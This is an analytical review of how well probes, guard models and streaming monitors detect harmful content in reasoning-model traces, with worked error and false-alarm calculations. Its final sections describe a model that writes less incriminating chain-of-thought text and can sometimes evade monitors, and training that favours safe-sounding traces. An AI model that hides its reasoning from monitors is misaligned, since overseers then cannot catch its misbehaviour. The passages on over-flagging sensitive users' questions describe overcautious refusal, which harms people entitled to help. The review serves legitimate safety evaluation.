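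Seven graduate students attempted the same prediction on 60 items. Those first given 100 labelled examples had an average F1 of 0.52 and a kappa of 0.29, and those given none had an F1 of 0.57 and a kappa of 0.50. Several used cues such as the length of the trace or the word "illegal". One estimated that studying the examples properly would take at least 12 hours.

With 60 items, this check can detect only large differences. If about 27% of the answers were safe, as in the full data for s1.1-7B, the F1 depends on roughly 16 safe items. A person who found 10 of them would have a recall of 63%, with a Wilson interval from 39% to 82%. The students were guessing what the model would do next, so the low kappas don't mean that people disagree about what counts as harmful.

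### Pooling over the whole trace

The probe that Chan and colleagues tested uses activations from a single token. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared that approach with combining activations from the whole prompt and trace in seven reasoning models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a harmful answer scores higher than one with a safe answer, so guessing gets 50%. The average AUROC over four kinds of training data was 72% for probes on the last token, 91% for average pooling and 92% for max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each activation across tokens. Scores from a single token changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the result depends heavily on where the trace stops.

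Three language models also predicted the harmfulness of the answer from the text of the trace. The best of the three for each reasoning model averaged 83%, compared with 96% for max-pooled probes trained on the reasoning model's own outputs.

This lead may come partly from recognising harmful requests rather than foreseeing the model's decision. The test prompts come from WildGuardMix, which contains both harmless and harmful requests, and a harmless request rarely leads to a harmful answer, so a probe can score well by telling the two apart. The results for other training data fit this explanation. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some probes on labelled text in a template that asks whether the text is harmful, without using any of the model's own traces. On the five Llama and Qwen models, max-pooled versions of these probes still averaged 95%. Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests,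 so their probes could not benefit from separating harmful requests from harmless ones, which may partly explain their lower scores.

Cases where the trace and the answer differ in harmfulness best test whether activations add something. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found such a mismatch in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. At a false positive rate of 5%, their probes caught about 40% of the mismatched cases, which is much better than chance but far below what an AUROC of 96% might lead a provider to expect.

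They also recorded the probe's output at every token and trained a second classifier on the shape of the resulting curve, such as its trend and where it ends. In the 34 of 112 comparisons where the original probe scored below 70%, this added an average of 21.7 points. The gains varied widely between models. On the Aegis dataset, with both classifiers trained on WildGuardMix, the five Llama and Qwen models gained about 5 points on average, while the two Gemma models gained 50 and 37. The original Gemma probes had AUROCs of 31% and 46%, so they ranked harmful cases below safe ones more often than not. The Gemma gains therefore came mostly from correcting probes that had failed on the new data.

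### Reading the prompt before reasoning begins

If much of the signal comes from the request, a detector could use it before the model writes any reasoning. HERALD, by Mohammad and Bayazıt, takes the activations at the last token of the prompt and measures how closely they align with a "harm" direction at each layer. The direction is a difference of means corrected for variation within each class:

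$$v_l\propto S_l^{-1}\left(\bar h_l^{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_l^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

Here $S_l$ measures how much prompts with the same label vary at layer *l*. A tiny network classifies the prompt from seven features of the resulting curve, such as how steadily it rises and at which layer it first becomes high. This curve runs across the layers at one token, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues' curve runs across the tokens of the prompt and trace.

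On OLMo2-7B, HERALD has an average F1 of 89.3 over eight sets of prompts, compared with 87.8 for the best of four guard models. The score at the last layer alone gives 87.8, so the shape of the curve adds 1.5 points. On the three other models that Mohammad and Bayazıt tested, HERALD averages 84.7 to 86.3, below the best guard. On jailbreak prompts, their table shows HERALD beating all four guards only with OLMo2-7B (98.4 against 96.9), although they write that it does so with every model. With the other three, it scores 92.1 to 95.8.

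In HERALD, which probes prompts, the last token works better than an average over all tokens (89.3 against 87.2). Chrabąszcz and colleagues found the opposite for reasoning traces. The results are compatible because the model has processed the whole request by the end of a prompt, while the end of a trace may be a closing remark that has little to do with the dangerous passage. A provider should therefore not copy a pooling method from one kind of probe to the other.

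HERALD classifies requests, so it cannot distinguish a trace in which the model refuses immediately from one in which it works out how to carry out the request before refusing. It could at most select traces for a slower detector to check, and it would miss any harmful trace that follows a request it classifies as safe.

### When activations beat reading the text

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested several methods on nine tasks they built for a 2026 Alignment Forum post. Most of the tasks involve predicting what a model will do next or identifying what influenced its reasoning. They trained three kinds of probe and a classifier based on word counts on examples of each task, and compared them with GPT-5.2, which received instructions and at most a few examples. Their main measure is recall multiplied by the share of negatives that the method classifies correctly, so a coin flip would score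 0.25.

One task was to predict whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. All the probes had an area under the ROC curve above 0.90, even when the training data came from a different subject. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance because it nearly always predicted that the model would stop. Another task was to detect whether the model had followed a hint in prompts where a "Stanford professor" suggests an answer. On familiar kinds of question, GPT-5.2 scored highest with 0.77, compared with 0.66 for a linear probe. On a new kind of question, GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46, while the best probe scored 0.67.

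Probes can also fail badly on new material. When predicting from a trace whether the model would later report high or low confidence, the probes did best on ethical dilemmas, though no method scored above 0.48. Their scores fell almost to zero on mathematical puzzles. On moral dilemmas, a linear probe (0.81) and GPT-5.2 with examples (0.83) were about equally good at detecting whether a model had given in to a user's opinion, but both fell to chance on a task about sarcasm.

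Trained methods beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. But Ivanova and colleagues chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 falls short with unfamiliar data, so this count is not an estimate of how often probes would win in general. Some of the gap also comes from decision thresholds. When the task was to predict when a model would issue a command to delete itself, GPT-5.2's confidence scores ranked the cases about as well as the probes did, but its yes-or-no decisions were worse.

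The word-count classifier is the most informative comparison because it uses no activations. On unfamiliar data, only it and one of the probes scored significantly above chance on average over the seven main tasks. Some of the probes' advantage over a prompted language model must therefore come from training on labelled examples. HarmThoughts supports this, since a text model fine-tuned on Claude's labels did better there than linear probes trained on Claude's labels.

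Harmful text appears in the trace itself, so a good text-based detector has the information it needs, and a probe's main advantage is that it uses little compute. Activations have more to add for predicting what a model will do next, which may not be evident from the text. The results so far mostly fit this distinction, but none of these studies tests it directly by training a probe and a strong text model on the same expert-labelled harmful passages.

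### Errors that a probe learns from its labels

Other models produced the labels used to train or score the HarmThoughts probes and the probes that predict harmful answers from traces. Ivanova and colleagues mostly avoided such labels by running the model many times and recording what it did. A simple probe trained on thousands of examples averages out most random labelling errors, but it learns systematic ones. For example, it could learn Claude's rule for labelling opening sentences, which make up to 13% of the sentences labelled as intent assessment in HarmThoughts.

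Chrabąszcz and colleagues use the guard model WildGuard to label answers as harmful or harmless, and acknowledge that this may introduce errors. WildGuard's F1 on answers in the TRACE benchmark was only 69.9, so probes trained on its labels may score highly partly because they reproduce its mistakes.

Comparing probes trained on different labels gives a rough idea of how much they gain from copying WildGuard. On the Llama and Qwen models, the template-trained probes, which learned from the datasets' own labels, score only 1 point lower than probes trained on WildGuard's verdicts. This suggests that the probes gain little from copying WildGuard on those models. On the two Gemma models, the gap with max pooling is 11 points, which could reflect copied errors or the lack of training examples from the model's own traces.

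Human labels would distinguish between these explanations. Experts could label a few hundred answers, mainly those where the probe and WildGuard disagree. Kakkar and colleagues could retrain their probes without the 13 traces that people labelled, then score them on the 691 sentences in those traces. The result would have a wide margin of error, about 8 points, but could still reveal a probe that agrees with Claude much more often than with people.

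## Detection while the model is still reasoning

Unlike a detector that classifies finished traces, a streaming detector checks the text while the model is still writing, so the provider can interrupt the model. This matters most where users see the trace live, because they have already seen whatever comes before the alarm. A provider that hides the trace can check it before releasing the answer, so a streaming detector mainly saves the compute needed to generate the rest.

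### Where the harm begins

A single label for a whole trace cannot show whether an alarm came at the right time. The cinema trace is unsafe as a whole, but after the first sentence the model has written only that somebody wants to see a film for free. To score a streaming detector, researchers need to know the onset of harm, which is the point at which the text so far first counts as harmful.

When annotators disagree about the onset of a harmful span, the same alarm can count as late, on time or false. In the cinema trace, Ben's span began at sentence 4, Ana's at sentence 5 and Carl's at sentence 6. An alarm at the end of sentence 5 is one sentence late by Ben's label, on time by Ana's and false by Carl's.

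Streaming monitors check text while the model is still writing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team) presents Qwen3Guard-Stream, which rates each token as safe, controversial or unsafe as it appears. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents the Streaming Content Monitor, which also scores tokens. The monitor in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the text at the end of each sentence. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, which forecasts harm that the model has not written yet.

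| Detector | Source of the onset labels | Labelled items | Text in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Training: model-written continuations and a judge. Test: annotators not named | 813 test answers | Answers, plus traces joined to answers in SentGuard's test |
| Streaming Content Monitor | A language model, then a rule based on parts of speech | 29,082 answers | Answers |
| SentGuard | Not named, but its developers inspected a subset | 8,900 responses, 1,200 of them for testing | Answers, plus traces joined to answers |
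| StreamGuard | None needed for training | The same 813 test answers | Answers |

The 813 answers, all unsafe, come from the Qwen team's public test data. Each is marked at the sentence where the harm begins, which is the first sentence in 91% of cases. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes before the end of that sentence, so a detector that flagged every answer at its first word would score perfectly. The set also contains few examples of harm that starts late, as it does in the cinema trace.

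In FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor's dataset, a language model labelled each sentence of an answer. A program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in every harmful sentence as harmful words. If "The side exits of a cinema open from the inside" were labelled harmful, the program would mark words such as "exits" and "open" but not "the". This gives the detector a label for every token, but the exact point where harm is marked as starting depends more on parts of speech than on how dangerous the words are.

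Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model label each sentence, and kept only answers whose sentence labels agreed with the label for the whole answer. This reduced the harmful answers from 14,064 to 12,837 and the harmless ones from 29,564 to 16,245. If they dropped answers for no other reason, the model had found a harmful sentence in 45% of the answers labelled harmless. The test set contains none of these answers. Some were probably harmful after all, and the rest are the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

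SentGuard's dataset, StreamSafe, marks the earliest sentence with evidence of harm in each unsafe response. Yu and colleagues recruited no outside annotators and inspected only a subset themselves, so a language model probably wrote most of the labels. They do not report how large the subset was or how many labels they corrected. The test responses include reasoning, but Yu and colleagues remove the tags that separate it from the answer and report one result for both. The responses average 160 tokens, far fewer than many reasoning traces.

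### When to stop the model

A single token is weak evidence, so the token-level detectors wait for more than one. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, a rule they take from Qwen3Guard-Stream. The Streaming Content Monitor can stop the model after detecting *k* harmful tokens, which need not be adjacent. The provider chooses *k*.

SentGuard gets more context by waiting for a sentence to end. It holds each sentence back from the user until it has checked the text so far, while the model writes the next one. Each check takes 36 milliseconds. At ordinary speeds, the user waits only for the last check. Pausing the model after every sentence would add 576 milliseconds to an average response. But SentGuard's "sentences" can also end at commas, and they average about 10 tokens. It would divide the eight cinema sentences into 11 pieces, including "No," as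 a separate piece.

StreamGuard estimates how harmful the rest of the text is likely to be. To make its training targets, Kavumba and colleagues had four models each write four continuations of a partial answer. Qwen3Guard then scored each completed answer from 0 to 1, and the average became the target:

$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16}s\big(x,\,y_{\le t},\,\tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

Here *x* is the request, $y_{\le t}$ the text so far, $\tilde y^{(m)}$ a continuation and *s* the judge's score. Suppose 12 of 16 continuations of the first three cinema sentences explain how to get in, and the judge scores these 1 and the others 0. The target is then 0.75, although the model has not yet written anything usable. An alarm at this point would be a reasonable forecast, but it would be a false alarm about the text if the model then refused immediately.

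StreamGuard's continuations came from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are ordinary chat models. Reasoning models change direction partway more often, so StreamGuard would probably need continuations from them for its forecasts to work well on traces.

### How early the alarms come

Of the 813 unsafe answers, the 8B version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9% (about 40 answers). The 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, in strict mode, flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9% (about 64). Even if the two guards missed entirely different answers, the gap in misses would be about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On a separate set of harmless answers that use dangerous-sounding words, their false positive rates were almost identical (4.5% and 4.6%).

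Kavumba and colleagues made StreamGuard more sensitive by training it on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average. This raised both the on-time share, to 95.1%, and the false positive rate, to 6.8%.

Yu and colleagues tested several guards on StreamSafe by rerunning each one after every new piece of text. The next table gives the share of unsafe responses that each guard flagged within the first two and first six pieces, and the share of safe responses that it flagged at any point. SentGuard's false positive rate is calculated from the rates on the other four test sets and the reported average.

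| Guard | Flagged within 2 pieces | Flagged within 6 pieces | Safe responses flagged | F1 on complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90% | 99.8% | 5% | 98.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 37% | 91% | 13% | not reported |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, full-text version | 52% | 95% | 45% | 95.3 |
| WildGuard | 62% | 93% | 45% | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 89% | 7% | 95.8 |

SentGuard does best in every column, but it was trained on data from the same sources as the test data, with the same kind of labels. On Safe-RLHF, an outside set of answers, SentGuard flagged 15% of safe responses, compared with 12% for LlamaGuard-4, but it caught 98% of unsafe responses within two pieces, compared with 78% for LlamaGuard-4.

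Training on partial text helps SentGuard flag unsafe responses earlier. When Yu and colleagues trained it only on complete responses, it flagged 67% of unsafe StreamSafe responses within two pieces, compared with 90% when its training included partial text.

These figures are measured from the start of the response rather than from the onset of harm, so an alarm before any harm appears also counts as a success. SentGuard flagged 55% of unsafe responses on the first piece. In the cinema trace, that piece would be "The user wants to see a film without buying a ticket", but the method for getting in doesn't start until the seventh piece. SentGuard probably isn't reacting only to the request, because StreamSafe includes safe and unsafe responses to similar requests. It may have learned how unsafe responses tend to open, which is useful only if other models' unsafe traces open the same way. Yu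 and colleagues could use their onset labels to report how many pieces lie between the onset and the alarm, and count premature alarms separately.

The Streaming Content Monitor's main result is just as hard to interpret. Li, Sheng and colleagues report a macro-F1 above 0.95 after the detector had processed an average of 18% of an answer's tokens. That is slow if the harm usually begins after 5% of the answer, but many alarms are premature if it usually begins after 30%.

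### False alarms over fifty sentences

The usual scoring rule counts a whole text as flagged if the guard raises an alarm at any point. *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies this rule to three streaming guards, including Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor. The rule matches actual use, where the provider stops the model at the first alarm.

False alarms add up when a detector checks each sentence, as they do when a guard judges a trace in windows. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of safe sentences and its errors are independent, it flags $1-0.995^{50}$, or about 22%, of safe traces with 50 sentences.

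In the StreamSafe results, running the full-text version of Qwen3Guard repeatedly on unfinished text raises its false positive rate at least fivefold. It flags 45% of safe responses at some point, but its F1 of 95.3 on complete responses means that it can flag at most about 8% of the same safe responses when run once on the full text.

In all the cases below, the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of safe sentences, an average of one for every four safe traces of 50 sentences. But errors tend to cluster in traces on sensitive subjects or in runs of neighbouring sentences.

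| How the false alarms fall | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same trace | 25% |
| Independently | 22% |
| Mostly in sensitive traces: 4.1% of sentences in one trace out of ten, 0.1% in the others | 13% |
| In runs of five sentences | about 5% |
| On every sentence of a few traces | 0.5% |

Dependence between errors lowers the number of traces flagged unless false alarms are negatively correlated, which is unlikely. It can also concentrate false alarms on certain subjects. In the third case, the detector interrupts 88% of safe traces on sensitive subjects and 5% of other safe traces. A nurse who asks about overdoses would find the model almost unusable, even though the average interruption rate is lower than with independent errors.

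Dependence between errors also weakens the rule that requires two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the rule would reduce the share of flagged traces from 22% to about 0.1%. If a false alarm has a 60% chance of recurring on the next sentence, the rule reduces the share only from about 10% to 6%. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so token-level detectors probably gain less from this rule than they would if their errors were independent.

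The Streaming Content Monitor's rule has a different problem, because its count of harmful tokens grows with the length of the text. With a hypothetical threshold of 10 tokens, a false positive rate of 0.5% per token and independent errors, a harmless answer of 400 tokens has two false alarms on average and almost never reaches the threshold. A harmless trace of 3,000 tokens has 15 on average and reaches it 93% of the time. A provider that moves such a detector from answers to traces should therefore count alarms within a fixed window.

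SentGuard's 5% false positive rate could grow in the same way. A 3,000-token trace has about 300 pieces, compared with 16 in an average StreamSafe response. If errors were independent and equally likely at every position, SentGuard would flag about 60% of safe traces of that length. The real figure is probably lower, because errors cluster and a guard has the least context at the beginning. Testing this directly on long traces would be easy. If a detector flags none of 300 randomly chosen safe traces, its false positive rate per trace is probably below 1%, regardless of how errors in different sentences depend on each other.

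### Harm that the model raises and then rejects

A reasoning model often mentions a harmful option to dismiss it. In the cinema trace, sentence 4 outlines a plan, sentences 5 and 6 give the method, and sentences 7 and 8 refuse. Without sentences 5 and 6, a reader would learn nothing usable, and stopping the model at sentence 4 would be a false alarm. A streaming detector should therefore let the model continue when it has only raised a harmful idea, and stop it when usable detail appears.

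StreamSafe partly allows for this. Its "uncertain" label covers text that shows signs of risk without clear harm. Once a response is unsafe, later text cannot make it safe again. But in the streaming tests, Yu and colleagues mostly treat "uncertain" as an alarm, so SentGuard may stop the model before the model can reject the idea.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecast to prevent false alarms. When a token-level guard raises an alarm, a second copy of the guard summarises how the text is likely to continue, reasons about the text and forecast together, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the model only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The second copy was trained on forecasts that GPT-4o wrote for partial answers, after Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed those that did not match the real continuation.

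The main measure is the share of harmless but sensitive requests that end in a refusal, as judged by GPT-5. With GPT-4o as the monitored model, the share fell from 28.4% with the small Qwen3Guard-Stream alone to 7.2% with FreoStream. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. Without the forecast, the shares were 28.7% and 20.9%, so the forecast accounts for the improvement. It hardly weakened the defence against attacks on GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time with the forecast and 12.0% without it.

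Wang and colleagues do not separate R1's reasoning from its answer in these results. On a reasoning trace, a correct prediction of refusal could still lead to the wrong decision. For example, after sentence 5 of the cinema trace, the second copy might correctly predict that the model will refuse, and so cancel an alarm about a method the trace already contains.

*SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grades each reasoning step instead of predicting later ones. A step's safety score combines a check for sensitive words (30%), a small language model's assessment of the step (50%) and a check against the rest of the trace (20%). The system lets safe steps pass and cuts off the trace at clearly unsafe ones. For a step in between, it writes several paraphrases and scores them too. If the scores vary widely, it rewrites the step and lets the reasoning model continue. The paper tests the system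 on traces from Qwen3-8B.

Attacks succeeded in 59.0% of cases without protection, in 45.1% with a filter on the final answer and in 12.3% with SFCoT, which rewrites doubtful reasoning steps. The percentages fit a sample of 195 prompts, which would mean that 24 attacks succeeded with SFCoT (Wilson interval 8% to 18%). Only three more succeeded when the system cut off doubtful steps instead of rewriting them, which is too few to show that rewriting is safer. Rewriting does seem to preserve the quality of the answers. A language-model judge rated them 4.6 out of 5 with rewriting and 2.1 with cutting.

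The graded score lets a mildly suspicious step through, but it doesn't show whether the model is about to reject the idea. Pan and colleagues report neither human labels for the steps nor a false positive rate per step, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.8% to 82.7% with SFCoT. They suggest that some prompts in their ordinary tasks carry safety risks, but this is implausible for school mathematics. False alarms, or the way the system divides and reassembles the trace, are more likely explanations.

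Stopping or rewriting a trace also makes it harder to tell whether the alarm was right, because nobody sees what the model would have written next. A provider that hides its traces from users could let a small random sample of flagged traces run to the end without releasing the answers. Experts could then mark where any harm begins and note whether the model went on to reject it.

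## Accuracy on unseen models and in deployed systems

ReasoningShield-3B scored an F1 of 91.8 on traces from the same four open-weight models that generated its training data. Li and colleagues also tested it on traces from four commercial models not used in its training (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Doubao Seed 1.6), and its F1 was 81.4. Whether a provider with a new model should expect a similar drop depends on why the score fell.

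### From open models to commercial ones

The table shows average F1 for five detectors. The three general-purpose models used ReasoningShield's prompt.

| Detector | Open models | Commercial models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8 | 81.4 | −10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0 | 82.5 | −6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 80.2 | −7.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 82.8 | 71.5 | −11.3 |
| WildGuard | 67.6 | 62.1 | −5.5 |

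Qwen2.5-72B scores slightly higher than ReasoningShield-3B on the commercial traces, but the lead is fewer than ten verdicts if both catch the same number of unsafe traces. The other four detectors also score lower on commercial traces than on open-model traces, although Li and colleagues trained none of them on open-model traces. So ReasoningShield's training can't be the only reason for the drop. Either commercial traces are harder to judge, or fewer of them are unsafe, which lowers F1 even if the detector works equally well.

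Li and colleagues count the unsafe traces for each source of questions but don't split them between open and commercial models. Their scores allow an estimate, because F1 for two groups together is a weighted average:

$$F1_{\text{both}}=(1-w)\,F1_{\text{open}}+w\,F1_{\text{commercial}}$$

Here *w* is the commercial group's share of the number of unsafe traces plus the number of flagged traces. On BeaverTails questions, ReasoningShield-3B scores 90.4 for open models, 64.6 for commercial models and 86.3 for both together, so *w* is 16%. If the commercial group's share of flagged traces is roughly the same as its share of unsafe ones, commercial models produced about 33 of the 210 unsafe traces. The 1B version's scores give almost the same number.

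| Source of the questions | F1, open | F1, commercial | F1, both | Unsafe traces | Of these, commercial (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 94.5 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 253 | 75 |
| SALAD-Bench | 94.0 | 84.8 | 90.6 | 287 | 106 |
| BeaverTails | 90.4 | 64.6 | 86.3 | 210 | 33 |
| JailbreakBench | 92.3 | 76.2 | 89.1 | 198 | 39 |

Li and colleagues' finding that F1 drops by only 2 to 4% on question sources absent from training, such as BeaverTails, holds for open models but not for commercial ones. For commercial models, F1 on BeaverTails is about 20 points lower than on the two sources used in training.

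Most of that gap may come from how few of the commercial models' traces are unsafe. Li and colleagues sampled 300 BeaverTails questions for this task. If those produced the open-model traces, the other 260 traces came from commercial models, and only about 13% of them are unsafe, compared with 59% of the open-model traces. If ReasoningShield-3B missed as many unsafe open-model traces as it wrongly flagged safe ones, it caught 90% of the unsafe traces and flagged 14% of the safe ones. With the same rates on the commercial traces, its F1 would be 64, close to the 64.6 it scored.

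ReasoningShield-3B's score of 64.6 is also imprecise. With about 33 unsafe traces, the sampling error is roughly 12 points in either direction. Qwen2.5-72B scores 75.4 on the same traces. If each model caught 30 of the 33 unsafe traces, ReasoningShield-3B had about 30 false alarms and Qwen about 17, so a difference of about 13 false alarms accounts for the 11-point gap.

Detection does lose accuracy on the commercial-model traces from AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench. Li and colleagues classify 600 test traces as in-domain, presumably the open-model traces from these two sources. About 60% of those are unsafe, compared with 46% of the 396 commercial ones. By the same calculation, F1 on the commercial traces should be 92, but it is about 86. This loss of about 6 points is a better estimate of the effect of changing models than the 26-point loss on BeaverTails.

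Only older guard models have separate scores for each commercial model, and they did worst on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their recall on its shortest traces ranged from 4% to 36%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 25 or 50 unsafe traces, which would mean the weakest guard caught one or two. If there were 25, the Wilson interval for the best guard's 36% is 20% to 55%. The explanation that Claude's educational framing misleads the guards is based only on reading examples. Removing the framing from the same traces and running the guards again would test it directly. It is also unclear whether the framing misleads ReasoningShield, because its scores combine all four commercial models.

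### Other languages, lengths and styles

All 18 guards in TRACE score higher on traces that answer Chinese prompts than on those that answer English ones. The average F1 is 70.9 for Chinese and 64.8 for English, and the best guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scores 88.5 and 82.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that guards are generally better at judging Chinese content.

Guards from Meta, Google and Alibaba are unlikely to all have this advantage. A larger share of unsafe traces in the Chinese set would raise nearly every score. For example, a guard with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 15% has an F1 of 80 if 42% of the traces are unsafe, and 84 if 60% are. The three models that labelled the traces also come from Chinese developers. If they make fewer mistakes in Chinese, guards will agree with their labels more often on Chinese traces. Comparing recall and false positive rates for each language,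 using human labels, would separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues split the data by the language of the prompt, so some of the "Chinese" traces may be partly in English. The guards' accuracy in a third language remains untested.

Recognizing some harms requires cultural knowledge. Li and colleagues describe a trace in which a model looks for funny comparisons between a patient's symptoms and fictional characters, and compares a headache to Shrek because he is "not very bright". ReasoningShield rated the trace safe. Li and colleagues count this as a miss and suggest that the detector lacked the cultural knowledge to recognize the comparison as demeaning. Many people would probably also consider the trace safe, and in a country where few people know the film, even experts might not notice the problem.

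Li and colleagues also tested ReasoningShield-3B on traces that they had extended to about 10,000 tokens. Its F1 was 89.7, compared with 28.1 for LlamaGuard-4, and they conclude that length does not weaken the signal. However, their accuracy figures show a drawback. Accuracy and F1 together are enough to calculate the share of all traces that a detector correctly flagged and the share that it correctly let through.

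| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Correctly flagged | Correctly let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield-3B | 86.8% | 89.7 | 57% | 29% |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 49.5% | 28.1 | 10% | 40% |

LlamaGuard-4 correctly let through 40% of the traces, so at least 40% must be safe. ReasoningShield-3B let through only 29%. It therefore flagged between 26% and 31% of the safe long traces, compared with about 10% in the main test. It still caught at least 95% of the unsafe ones, but the longer traces seem to have roughly tripled its false-alarm rate. A provider whose model reasons at length would need to know about this increase, which the F1 score alone doesn't show.

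The test with 500 disguised traces includes no safe ones, so it measures only recall, which was 87% for ReasoningShield-3B and 33% for LlamaGuard-4. It therefore doesn't show whether an academic style makes ReasoningShield flag harmless traces. The five versions of each trace share most of their content, so the sample may be equivalent to little more than 100 independent traces, which would give an interval of 79% to 92% for ReasoningShield-3B's recall. Li and colleagues don't report results separately for each kind of disguise. Partial translation and rewriting in an academic or poetic style are the most relevant kinds when a detector is applied to a new language or model.

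The topics in deployment may also differ from those in the test set. ReasoningShield-3B's precision is 94% for economic harm but 79% for sexual content and 81% for violence. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figures to borderline material such as fictional violence and erotica. A writing service would therefore probably have more false alarms than one would expect from the average precision.

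### What developers report about thinking text

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* covers harmful text in the model's thinking and, separately, signs of bad aims. Anthropic tested for harmful text with malicious and ambiguous prompts in several languages and with known jailbreaks. It judged the thinking and the final output separately and found harmful content less often in the thinking. The card does not give the two rates, so readers can't tell how large the difference is or whether it could be due to chance.

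Anthropic also deployed a classifier that checks the thinking text as the model writes it. When the classifier flags a passage, the system encrypts it so that the user cannot read it, and the model continues. In the card's example, a user asks for code that steals login cookies from visitors to a website, and the text breaks off just before the code begins. This shows that the classifier can act in time, but the card gives no precision, recall or false positive rate for it. It also does not report how many passages the classifier flagged or how many flagged passages humans reviewed.

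To check for bad aims, Anthropic ran the model on 9,833 prompts and had an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, look for deception, harmful plans and distress in the thinking. Sonnet flagged deception in 0.37% of cases (about 36) and harmful plans or views in 0.04% (about four). People then reviewed the flagged cases. All the cases of rationalising a harmful output involved role-play, as did about 40% of the deception cases.

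Before this check, the classifiers averaged 95% accuracy on a small internal set of difficult examples. The card doesn't give the size of that set or separate figures for misses and false alarms. On ordinary prompts, the false alarm rate was evidently well below 5%, because the classifiers flagged only about 40 of 9,833 conversations in total, and a 5% rate would have meant nearly 500 false alarms. Their recall on ordinary prompts could differ just as much from the test result.

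The card does not mention a sample of unflagged conversations, so the percentages show only what the classifiers found. To show that missed harmful plans are no more common than the 0.04% that the classifiers flagged, people would have to read about 7,500 unflagged conversations and find no harmful plans.

A year and a half later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring on a much larger scale. OpenAI monitors the model's complete internal activity, including its chains of thought, and checks all external use that involves tools. These monitors look for misaligned behaviour, such as actions the model isn't authorised to take. The overview doesn't report the monitors' precision or recall, or how often the chains of thought contain harmful text.

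In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, which may be right. But it also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor relied on that text, some of the reduction could come from the monitor missing a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks from both models would help separate the two explanations.

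### What outsiders can't check

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet displayed its thinking, outsiders could look for harmful passages the classifier had missed, because those stayed readable, but they could not measure its precision, because the passages it flagged were encrypted. When a provider shows only a summary, outsiders can do neither. Suppose the summary of the cinema trace is "The model considered how someone might get in without a ticket and decided to decline." A detector that labels this safe is correct about the summary. But outsiders can't tell from the summary whether the original trace contained a usable method, whether the provider's own detector caught it, or whether the summarising model removed it.

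Hidden traces also make old validation results harder to update. Li and colleagues could not repeat their Claude test on the later models that return only summaries, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem with educational framing has grown or disappeared. To allow such a test, a provider could let outside experts label a random sample of traces on its premises, then publish only the results.

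### When training changes the trace

A detector that was accurate on a model's traces may become less accurate after further training, because the model may write differently. Anthropic did not apply its usual character training to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking, but its system card warns that training on the answers could still affect the thinking. Rewarding an answer also reinforces the trace that led to it, so if safe-sounding traces lead to safe answers more often, training will favour traces that sound safe. OpenAI reports that monitorability has decreased in GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade monitors. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors, and OpenAI has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. These findings mainly concern a model's aims. If a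 model stops writing out dangerous methods, a content detector will correctly find less. But if the model gives the same methods in milder words, a detector validated on older traces may miss them. To notice such misses, a provider would need experts to label a new random sample of traces after each major round of training, including traces that the detector did not flag.
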